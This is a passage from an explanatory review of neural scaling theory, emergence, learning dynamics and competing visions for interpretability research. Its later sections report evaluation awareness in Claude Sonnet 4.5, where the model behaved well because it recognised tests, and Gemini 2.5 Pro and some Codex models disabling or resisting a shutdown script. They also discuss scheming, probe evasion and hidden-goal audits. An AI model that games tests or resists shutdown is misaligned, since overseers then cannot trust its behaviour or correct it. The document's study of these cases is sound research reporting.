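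$$L_n = \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}\left(\frac1k - \frac{1}{k+1}\right) = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

A model with 9 skills has a loss of 0.1, and one with 99 has a loss of 0.01. Learning the hundredth skill takes the loss on some predictions from 1 to 0 in a single step, but it lowers the average loss by only about 0.0001, so a plot of the average would look smooth.

More generally, if $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the removable part of the loss is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the number of skills $n$ is proportional to the number of weights $N$, so the removable part of the loss is also proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$.

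Data requirements grow faster than weights because rarer skills need more text. Suppose a language model has to see 100 examples of a skill to learn it. The 9th skill in the simple case turns up once in 90 predictions, so learning it takes 9,000 training examples. The 99th turns up once in 9,900, so it takes 990,000. Going from 9 skills to 99 therefore takes 11 times the weights but 110 times the data. In general, this model of scaling gives a data exponent of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. Researchers can test this relation by measuring the exponents for weights and data separately.

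Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input contained a marker for one subtask and a string of 100 bits, and the network had to predict whether the sum of three of those bits was odd or even. Each subtask used a different set of three bits, and some subtasks were much more common than others. The overall loss fell smoothly as a power law, but the loss on any one subtask stayed flat and then dropped. Bigger networks, and networks trained on more data, solved more of the subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

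The researchers had built this task to satisfy their assumptions, so it shows only that the theory can be true of some data. The evidence from language is weaker. They measured the loss of the Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss fell abruptly at one model size, as the theory predicts when a prediction depends on a single skill. For most tokens, it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if most predictions depend on many skills, but an explanation that covers both sharp and gradual improvement is hard to refute. They also point out that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

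They then tried to find the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, calculated how the loss on each one would change with the model's weights, and grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many groups made sense. In one, for example, the model was continuing a numerical sequence. The theory predicts that the sizes of the groups should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08, and the measured value was −1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with quite different ones.

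*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) assumes that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, and describes this as probably its riskiest assumption. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) drops part of that assumption and extends the model so that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. The original model appears to be a limiting case of this extension. The original also assumes that skill frequencies follow a power law. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) tries to avoid this assumption by deriving scaling from the structure of the algorithms a network can move between during training.

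If the quantisation model is roughly right, understanding a network would mean listing its quanta, and a researcher could forecast when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. But skills may also depend on one another, which the basic theory doesn't account for. For example, a model presumably can't learn to carry digits before it recognises numbers.

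### Whether sudden abilities are real

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, is the source of the earlier argument that some abilities look sudden only because of how researchers score answers. Its standard example is addition. Quanta Magazine reported that larger models predicted the sequence of digits more and more accurately, although a test that accepts only perfect sums shows no improvement until the models are large.

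Small test sets can have a similar effect. Suppose a small model solves one sum in a thousand and the test has 100 sums. The model will score zero about 90% of the time and look as if it can't add at all. A test with 100,000 sums would show a low accuracy that grows with model size.

If Schaeffer's team are right, forecasting should be easier. For example, three models, each ten times larger than the last, might get each token of an answer right with probability 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If errors are independent, they would get ten-token answers entirely right 0.6%, 3% and 11% of the time. A researcher who looked only at complete answers might expect little from the next model. Extrapolating the per-token probabilities gives 0.9 for that model, which implies a success rate of about 35%.

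Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". This goes further than the evidence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) says the result covers some of the abilities that Wei and colleagues called emergent, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, denies that the claimed abilities disappear at all. The survey also questions the count behind the claim that most metrics show no emergence, because Schaeffer's team counted a result as emergent only if it scored above 100 on their scale, which the survey considers very strict.

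Schaeffer's argument makes a jump in complete answers easier to predict, but the jump can still matter even if the probabilities behind it rise smoothly. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a developer who wants working programs gets something from the large model that the small one could not provide.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that averaging results over easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold, even when performance on each group improves more smoothly. A model may also seem to have gained an ability when it has only become better at working out the task from examples in the prompt, so the same source recommends testing with and without examples.

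Other researchers define emergence by what happens inside the model. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) requires several tasks to improve nonlinearly together because the model has learned some structure in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls an ability mechanistically emergent if the large model's mechanism differs in kind from the small model's. Testing either definition requires finding the mechanism, so changing the metric can't settle whether an ability is emergent. Induction heads are a fairly good example, because the score that changes sharply as they form is computed directly from the loss, with no pass/fail threshold.

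### Why stronger patterns come first

Michaud and colleagues assume that networks learn the most useful things first. In a much simpler kind of network, researchers can derive the order and timing of learning.

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another, with no nonlinear function in between. It can't compute anything that a single matrix couldn't, but it learns differently, because the effect of changing one matrix depends on the other. Simon and colleagues describe a result by Saxe and colleagues (2014) that, with uncorrelated inputs and suitable starting weights, training splits into separate problems, one for each pattern that links inputs to outputs. The strength of a pattern, $s$, is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. In data about living things and their properties, for example, the difference between plants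 and animals would be a strong pattern and the difference between robins and sparrows a weak one.

For one pattern, each layer contributes a single number, and the network has learned the pattern when the product $a = w_1 w_2$ reaches $s$. The loss is $\tfrac12(s-a)^2$, so training changes the two numbers at the rates

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \frac{w_2(s-a)}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = \frac{w_1(s-a)}{\tau},$$

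where $\tau$ sets the time scale and is longer for a lower learning rate. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ start out equal, they stay equal, so $w_1^2 = w_2^2 = a$. The product rule then gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{2a(s-a)}{\tau}.$$

This is the equation for a population that grows exponentially until it runs out of room. Starting from $a_0$, it reaches half of $s$ at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right).$$

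With $a_0 = 0.01$, a pattern of strength 2 is halfway there at about $1.3\tau$, and one of strength 0.5 at about $3.9\tau$. The table gives the share of each pattern that the network has learned:

| Time | Strength 2 | Strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 2% |
| $\tau$ | 22% | 5% |
| $2\tau$ | 94% | 13% |
| $4\tau$ | 100% | 53% |
| $6\tau$ | 100% | 89% |

At first, the weak pattern is closer to its target, as a fraction of that target, than the strong one. The strong pattern soon overtakes it and is nearly complete before the weak one has grown much. The slow start has the same cause as the plateau in Singh's toy model, described earlier.

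The network learns the two patterns at different times because it has more than one layer. With a single layer, the equation would be $da/dt = (s-a)/\tau$, and both patterns would be halfway learned at about $0.7\tau$. Smaller starting weights make the gap much wider. If $a_0$ is one millionth instead of one hundredth, the halfway points move to $3.6\tau$ and $13.1\tau$. Simon and colleagues report that more layers, noisier training steps and a penalty on large weights also strengthen the tendency to learn one thing at a time.

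Researchers can calculate the strengths from the data before training starts and use them to predict when the network will learn each pattern. The prediction is exact only for a network too simple to be useful, and nobody can predict before training when a circuit will form in a language model.

Making a network's initial outputs larger can change how it learns. Simon and colleagues trained a network with 200 neurons to copy one with three. When they scaled the output down, the 200 neurons grew and turned until they clustered around the directions of the three. When they scaled it up, the neurons barely moved, although the loss still fell. Theorists call the first regime rich and the second lazy. In a fully lazy network, the internal features stay much as they were at random initialisation, so interpretability research has no learned features to find. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence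 that fine-tuning a language model comes close to the lazy regime, which would fit the many experiments in which fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly and left existing mechanisms in place.

### Simplicity bias in language models

Language models are far from linear, but they also seem to learn simple patterns first. Biderman and colleagues describe work by Michaelov and colleagues (2025), who compared models' predictions during training with simple counts from text. Very early in training, the predictions resemble unigram frequencies, so the model favours common tokens whatever comes before them. The predictions soon resemble bigram frequencies, which depend on the previous token, and then trigram frequencies, which depend on the previous two. The order was the same for models of different sizes and architectures.

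Early in training, language models' predictions resemble bigram counts. Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the mechanism and found that models form a bigram subnetwork at this stage. The general regularity suggests what to look for in an early checkpoint, and the mechanistic finding shows that the resemblance comes from an identifiable part of the model.

Other researchers have found a similar order outside language. Refinetti and colleagues (2023) showed that classifiers first use differences between the class averages, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. Belrose and colleagues (2024) extended this to real data. They found that a network's loss on artificial data that share only the simple statistics of the real data followed a U-shaped curve during training. The loss fell as the network learned those statistics, then rose as it began to rely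 on structure that the artificial data lack.

The linear network does not by itself explain all this, because "strong", "frequent" and "simple" are different properties. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may actually favour patterns that occur unusually often, which also tend to be simple in natural data. A researcher could separate frequency from simplicity by making a complicated pattern common and a simple one rare, then checking which the model learns first. Networks also have a related preference for functions that vary slowly with the input, but Biderman and colleagues warn that neither preference is a straightforward generalisation of the other.

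One of their open problems shows how imprecise the theory still is. OpenFold, which predicts proteins' three-dimensional shapes, seems to learn one spatial dimension after another. Its predictions early in training look like the final ones flattened as faithfully as possible into fewer dimensions. This looks like a simplicity bias, but nobody knows which version of the theory it fits, or whether the theory could have predicted it.

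### Measuring complexity by volume

A law about simple solutions needs a definition of simplicity. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures a solution's complexity by how much the weights can vary around it without raising the loss. A solution that allows more variation is simpler, because its weights don't have to be specified as precisely. Counting the weights isn't enough, because many of them may have little effect on what the network does.

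Take a single weight $w$ whose best value is 0, and ask how wide the range is in which the loss stays below $\epsilon$. If the loss is $w^2$, the condition is $|w| < \epsilon^{1/2}$, so the width is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss is $w^4$, the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the first range is 0.02 wide and the second 0.2. With many weights, the width becomes a volume, and for small $\epsilon$ it behaves roughly like

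$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. It is $1/2$ for $w^2$ and $1/4$ for $w^4$, and the lower value means a simpler solution.

In an ordinary statistical model, every weight behaves like the first case, so $d$ weights give $\lambda = d/2$. A weight with no effect adds nothing. Weights can also share their effect, as in the two-layer linear network. If the loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, all the points on the curve $w_1w_2=1$ are equally good. From any of them, the loss rises only in the one direction that leads off the curve, so $\lambda$ is $1/2$ instead of 1. Twice the coefficient is therefore something like an effective number of weights.

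The theory also suggests why learning might happen in stages. Watanabe's results are about Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all possible weights in proportion to how well they explain the data. With $n$ examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of approximately

$$nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the average loss in that region. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 5, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 15. The complicated solution gains $0.01n$ from its lower loss and pays $10\ln n$ for its complexity. It becomes the better choice at about 9,100 examples, and most of the probability then moves across quite suddenly, although neither solution has changed. Varma's explanation of grokking has a similar form, with the size of the weights in place of the volume.

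Simon and colleagues describe developmental interpretability (Hoogland and colleagues, 2023) as an attempt to understand training as a series of such transitions. Its researchers estimate $\lambda$ at successive checkpoints and look for changes, which could reveal a new mechanism even when the loss curve looks smooth. They don't need to know in advance what the mechanism is.

Like other attempts to forecast from checkpoints, these studies still rely largely on hindsight. Real training follows one path through the weights instead of sampling all of them, so a transition in the Bayesian theory may occur at a different point in a training run, or not at all. Researchers also cannot measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so they have to estimate it by sampling nearby weights. A rise in the coefficient means that the solution has become more complex, but because the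 coefficient is a single number, researchers cannot tell from it whether the rise comes from an induction head or from memorised names.

### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues believe that results like these are the beginnings of one theory, which they propose to call learning mechanics. In their view, researchers already have unusually good access to what they want to explain, because they know the architecture, the data, the loss and the rule that updates the weights, and can record every number during training. The obstacle is that these parts interact in complicated ways. Physicists face the same difficulty with gases, and they predict pressure and temperature without following each molecule. Learning mechanics would likewise predict averages over many weights and examples, and its claims would have to be numerical and testable by experiment.

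Two of their examples show what such a prediction looks like. The first concerns curvature. If the loss along some direction is $\tfrac12 h w^2$, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ takes $w$ to

$$(1-\eta h)\,w.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies $w$ by −0.9 when the curvature is 19, so $w$ shrinks. When the curvature is 21, each step multiplies $w$ by −1.1, so it swings back and forth with growing size. The boundary is at $2/\eta$, or 20. When Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on the whole data set at every step, the highest curvature rose to about $2/\eta$ and then stayed close to it in all three architectures. It stays there because the growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down. Theorists can't yet explain why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

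The second example is a method for choosing learning rates that saves developers money. The best learning rate for a narrow transformer is usually too high for a wide one, and finding the right value by trial and error on a huge model is very expensive. Yang and colleagues worked out how to adjust the learning rate and starting weights with width so that internal features keep changing during training, even in an infinitely wide network. Under these rules, the best learning rate stays almost the same as the model gets wider, so developers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. The mathematics strictly applies only to infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary sizes.

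Simon and colleagues also argue that different networks have enough in common for general laws to exist. In one study they cite, the internal representations of language models became more similar to those of vision models as the language models improved. This bears on the hope, mentioned at the start, that large networks settle on the same concepts. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge more recent work showing that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

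### What laws and mechanisms could give each other

Simon and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science", because it relies more on human judgement than on mathematical principles. For example, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for a quarter of prompts. The field does produce numbers, such as the 87% faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit, but that number measures how well one account fits one model, and no theory predicts its value.

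They consider this natural, because concepts that are meaningful to people are hard to put into equations. Nobody can write down a formula that separates pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, which is why engineers train networks to do it. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), a collection of interviews with researchers, Preetum Nakkiran makes the related point that the germ theory of disease and the theory of evolution were real advances in understanding, although neither was a set of equations. A qualitative science can therefore be a good one, but developers can't use it to make numerical predictions about a model that doesn't exist yet.

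Mathematical theory could help interpretability by testing its assumptions. Researchers usually assume that features are directions, that a circuit sits in a limited part of the model, that only a few features matter for any input, and that complicated computations consist of simpler ones. At present they test these assumptions by trying a method and seeing how it performs. A theory might, for example, derive from the data and the training procedure when features should be sparse, and researchers would then know in advance where a sparse autoencoder is likely to fail. Theory could also explain why a mechanism forms. Simon and colleagues compare this to the role of evolution in biology, where knowing how an organ came about makes it easier to understand.

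Interpretability can give theorists better problems. Much of the older theory assumed very simple data, such as random numbers, and its predictions did not carry over to practice. Mechanistic studies show how structure in the data leads to a particular mechanism, which theorists can then try to derive. They have already done this for induction heads and for the sines and cosines that networks use for modular addition, after researchers discovered both mechanisms by examining trained networks.

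### Doubts about a general theory

Several researchers interviewed by Goldblum and colleagues doubt that such a theory is possible or would be useful. Alex Smola calls understanding functions of this kind in general "mission impossible". Zachary Lipton says that in 2023, theory had not caught up even with the deep learning of 2014. Developers had since moved on to models trained in several stages on web text, human feedback and specialised data, which makes a theory even harder to develop. He also thinks people misremember how well they understood older methods. Engineers used to design features by hand, and no theory explained why some features were good. Deep learning models now learn their features during training, and this step is still unexplained.

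Nakkiran expects useful theory eventually, but he points out that nobody has defined what it should be about. If "deep network" covers every possible architecture, it includes networks that can simulate any computer, and the theory would have to cover all of learning. If it covers only today's architectures, the result is a theory of transformers, which may be obsolete in ten years. The same problem arises with "natural data". Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of learning also needs a theory of data, and list this among their open problems. Until someone solves it, a law can be exact for random inputs without giving any definite prediction for English.

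They answer the other doubts by arguing that a theory can be useful without being complete. Scaling laws and the rules for learning rates already help with the largest models, although nobody can derive such a model's behaviour from first principles. Biderman and colleagues add that randomness in training is no obstacle in itself, since genetics and thermodynamics both describe highly random processes with statistical laws. These are good replies to the claim that theory is impossible, but they are less persuasive as evidence that the pieces will fit together, because the successes so far concern the loss, the curvature and the training settings.

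None of those quantities has a meaning in the ordinary sense. Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. In the linear network, the theory identifies each pattern and predicts when one of strength 2 will appear, but a person has to look at that pattern to see that it separates plants from animals. No theory yet identifies the patterns in a language model, and we can't tell from a forecast loss of 2.7 whether the model will tell users the truth or flatter them.

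## Disagreements over what the field should aim for

Nobody can yet explain completely how a large language model works, or predict from its training data how it will behave. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing either goal. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would concentrate on practical safety problems. Within days Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published a defence of the goal the team had dropped. Other researchers think those in the field study training too little, and some doubt that interpretability deserves much investment.

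### Complete reverse engineering

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, wants researchers to understand neural networks fully. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs. Each printout reveals little, and together they can suggest a misleading picture. A programmer who switches to a debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks full understanding matters most when behaviour can't distinguish between competing explanations. For example, a model that is scheming (behaving well now so it can pursue another aim later) could give the same answers as an honest one.

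Gao also argues that future AI systems will probably be very different from today's. A developer who doesn't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. Similarly, software that someone fixed by trying settings at random tends to break again. Gao says many of the practical methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

Gao has no exact definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can still measure progress towards it. To test features, they can write an explanation of when each one is active, use it to predict the feature's activations on new text, and run the model with the predicted activations in place of the real ones. Explanations are better if the model's performance drops less. To test circuits, Gao favours causal scrubbing. For example, researchers might claim that one attention head in a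 circuit carries only the position of a repeated name. If they are right, replacing the head's output with its output from any other prompt that repeats a name in the same position should not make the model worse. If the model does get worse, the head was carrying information they had missed.

Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests Gao and his colleagues can think of. They therefore use weaker tests and plan to tighten them as the methods improve. Gao admits this gives researchers a poor incentive, because a circuit that passes a stricter test takes more work but may look no more impressive than an older circuit.

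His main evidence of progress comes from weight-sparse models. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a harder test. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the heads outside the GPT-2 circuit, they used averages over similar prompts. Gao's team used averages over all the pre-training text, which don't even indicate that a name belongs in a certain place.

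The comparison gives the newer method an advantage, because the team trained its models from scratch to have simple circuits. Gao guesses that researchers could extend the approach to existing models. He also concedes that neurons chosen at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated. He next aims for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, and hopes researchers would learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

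One reader who replied to Gao called the goal unattainable because the world is very detailed, a model absorbs a lot of that detail, and no person can hold it all in mind. Asking only one question at a time doesn't help much, because being certain of the answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. This is hard even in a small model like GPT-2 Small, where backup heads take over when researchers remove the name movers. If the goal is only more reliable answers, without certainty, the reader asks how it differs from the practical approach.

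Another reader defended Gao by pointing out that developers using practical methods find a signal of bad behaviour, such as a probe for lying, and then select or train models to reduce that signal. This rewards a model for lying in ways the probe can't detect. Someone who understood the cause of the lying could correct it directly. This is a good argument that full understanding would be valuable, but it doesn't show that full understanding is achievable, and Gao himself says it might not be.

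### Choosing methods by their results

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, is partly about the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 working on them and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The reconstructions improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error made possible. The team learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary probes. The prediction turned out to be mostly false.

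They now begin with a long-term safety goal and choose what they call a proxy task, a problem in today's models with a measurable result. A task is suitable only if success would convince them they had made progress towards the goal. They then try the simplest methods first, including rewording the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

Their leading example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the usual alignment tests before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers had only a very incomplete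 understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet, but they needed only the steering vector to do this.

The 8% figure has another possible explanation. If the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the misaligned answers instead of revealing them. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but considers it important to check.

In another case, the Google DeepMind team needed only the model's outputs and did not examine its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer, and the instructions said that the machine would shut down before it had finished them all. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after a direct request to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added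 a sentence saying that shutdown came first, Gemini complied every time. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the added instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

The Gemini study isn't mechanistic interpretability by the two criteria of Barez and colleagues. The team agrees but doesn't see this as a problem. Its scope now includes any work that either uses a model's internals or tries to explain its behaviour, and it says that work on internals turned out to be no more rigorous than other work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026) takes a similar view and argues that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and improvements it makes possible outside the field.

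One reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years. The team accepts that this may be true, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do. But they reply that most interpretability researchers already prefer such work, so one more researcher would probably do more good on a practical problem. They recommend exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a task that would test whether the findings are real.

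Their best example partly supports the objection. Lindsey told them that objective tasks are useful for checking results at the end of a project, but not particularly helpful during the research. His team follows its curiosity until it understands what is happening. The Sonnet result is therefore good evidence for testing ideas on practical problems, but weaker evidence for using those problems to choose what to study.

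Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test made of such cases but would miss a model that planned its lies more carefully.

The two camps disagree most clearly about small models. Gao wants to start with them because researchers can hope to understand them completely. The Google DeepMind team thinks they are poorly suited to open-ended exploration, since a finding in GPT-2 Small may be a quirk of that model. Gao would consider a perfectly faithful circuit in a tiny model a major success, while the Google DeepMind team would judge it by how useful it was.

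This dispute stems from a disagreement about what partial understanding leaves out. Google DeepMind suspects that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main causes of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It attributes the field's successes to the legible part and is willing to leave the rest unexplained. Gao fears hidden failures largely because of what the unexplained part might contain. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that each camp has recognised something important and missed something else, and credits the pragmatic camp with keeping research tied to real behaviour and data.

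### Explaining where behaviour comes from

Gao and Google DeepMind mostly discuss models that have finished training. Biderman and colleagues think the work should begin earlier. They use the film-making phrase "fix it in post" for the habit of leaving problems to be corrected after the main work. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 responded to prompts such as "CEO" with pictures of mostly white men, so OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the bias remained in the model. After Google Photos labelled Black people as apes, Google eventually stopped it from recognising primates altogether.

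They similarly complain that most mechanistic interpretability describes what a trained model computes without explaining why training produced that computation. They blame this partly on companies, which need to explain particular answers their products give, and partly on anxiety about advanced AI.

Biderman and colleagues propose three abilities as tests of whether a science of AI is making progress:

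| Ability | What researchers would have to do | Where the work stands |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Forecast a property of a model before training ends, and ideally before it begins | Routine for the loss, much harder for particular abilities or biases |
| Intervene | Notice during training that a model is developing a problem, and redirect it | Possible for some mechanisms in controlled experiments |
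| Design | Choose a property in advance and build a training procedure that reliably produces it | Barely begun |

Research on memorisation provides an example of prediction. Before running any experiments, Biderman and other researchers predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text they saw later in training. Their first results suggested that order made no difference, but later studies with better methods found that it did. Because the researchers had stated their prediction first, it could be publicly shown to be wrong, and the later confirmation is more convincing.

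Developers are far from being able to design how a model behaves, and bias in image generators is one example. No known training method makes the share of women a generator shows in each profession match their share in employment statistics. Matching the share of women in the training pictures to those statistics doesn't achieve this.

Passing these tests would not prove that anyone understood training, because a researcher could predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier runs, or find a good procedure by trying thousands. Biderman and colleagues want predictions that follow from an explanation. Darwin made one in 1862, after examining an orchid from Madagascar that kept its nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. Something had to pollinate the orchid, so he predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades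 later.

Developmental interpretability and the work of Biderman and colleagues both study training, but with different aims. Developmental interpretability tracks measures such as the local learning coefficient, and Barez and colleagues describe it as an attempt to formalise mathematically how a model's representations, complexity and abilities develop. A correct account of when a network passes from one stage to the next would be a success even if it concerned no behaviour that anyone cared about. Biderman and colleagues start from a behaviour, such as memorising private data, and want to know what caused it and how to train a model without it. Learning mechanics, which seeks numerical laws, has an aim closer to that of developmental interpretability.

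Engineers can reply that AI has improved enormously without such a science. Biderman and colleagues don't dispute this, but they answer that methods found by trial and error often stop working at a different scale, and that nobody can foresee the failures. Some people consider networks too complicated for theory. Biderman and colleagues respond that a partial theory should be judged by whether it guides interventions better than a description of the finished model does. They also reject the idea that AI systems could do the research and produce better models without people understanding why, because developers would then have two opaque processes instead of one.

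Safety pragmatists object that companies are releasing models now, and someone has to reduce the harm before a theory of training exists. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, but argue that recurring failures, such as prompts that get around a model's safety training, result from relying on such fixes. They would like to see more approaches like filtering the training data and gradient routing, both described earlier.

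These replies don't address how to check a finished model. A hospital that has bought a model can't change how the developer trained it and may not know what data the developer used. A general theory of training also wouldn't reveal that an employee had planted a backdoor, so someone would still have to examine the model itself. The study of training is therefore more useful for making good models than for checking a suspicious one.

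Some companies want to combine the approaches. Goodfire says that developers today see the effects of training only dimly and after the fact, and can't reliably control them. Its proposal, *intentional design*, is to use interpretability to see what a model is learning and adjust training accordingly. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this idea, but the idea is also a natural way to attempt the kind of intervention that Biderman and colleagues describe.

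### The sceptics

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field rested on a mistake, because AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of single neurons.

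They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind is unlikely to capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times shorter. If so short an explanation were enough, they say, engineers could presumably make the model itself far smaller. A shorter account has to leave out unusual cases, and those are often the dangerous ones.

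This is a strong argument against summarising a whole model in a paragraph, but few researchers want to do that. An explanation of one behaviour can be short because it leaves out everything else the model does. A few sentences can explain how an induction head handles any repeated sequence. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because those sentences would not have led anyone to expect that an induction head in a larger model would help with translation.

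Hendrycks and Hiscott's other argument is the field's record. They list five lines of work that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- Pictures of what activates a neuron in an image classifier are often too abstract to match with a human concept.
- Saliency maps turned out to be unreliable, for the reason given earlier.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning, until researchers tried another data set and found a different one.
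- DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those parts explained less.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that funders should assume the approach will fail.

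The list is less damaging to mechanistic interpretability than it looks. Olah coined the name to distinguish his work from saliency maps, so the failure of saliency maps counts against a rival approach. The work on Chinchilla took months, but attribution graphs, when they work, have since made such analysis much faster. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) says that the number of success stories is rising fast, even though researchers are used to sceptical or dismissive responses.

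Biderman and colleagues cite some of the same failures, including the BERT neuron, but conclude instead that researchers should test every explanation on inputs unlike those it was based on. If a neuron detects a concept, it should still do so in another data set. An explanation should also predict where the model will fail. On this view, the BERT result shows that the early standards were too low, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott see it as a sign that the neuron was the wrong thing to study.

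The sceptics instead recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. It counts as mechanistic interpretability under the criteria of Barez and colleagues, and Lindsey's team used the same kind of method on Sonnet 4.5. In practice, the sceptics and Google DeepMind recommend much the same work, and the sceptics' dispute is with people who want to explain models circuit by circuit.

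### Searching for a hidden goal

Without a common test, the camps could argue indefinitely about the value of different methods. Marks and colleagues (2025) designed something close to one. They fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, then asked teams of researchers who did not know the goal to find it. The teams used different techniques, so the techniques could be compared.

Google DeepMind cites this exercise as proof that a proxy task can focus on understanding a model and still have a clear result. It also lists extracting a hidden goal as one of the tasks sparse autoencoders have helped with. But it notes that the researchers received a data set in which a small share of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. If a model acquired a bad goal by accident, its developer might have no such documents to find.

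In the similar exercise by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, described earlier, the activation verbaliser helped only when the agents had no data to search or were searching in the wrong place. A result from such an exercise is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each team had access to. None of these searches required a full account of how the model pursued its goal.

### How developers use internals in safety assessments

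Anthropic now includes evidence from inside its models in system cards, the reports it publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it says it experimented with attribution graphs, sparse-autoencoder features and activation oracles, which take questions about a model's activations and answer in words. It presents them as practical tools, alongside a much larger set of behavioural tests.

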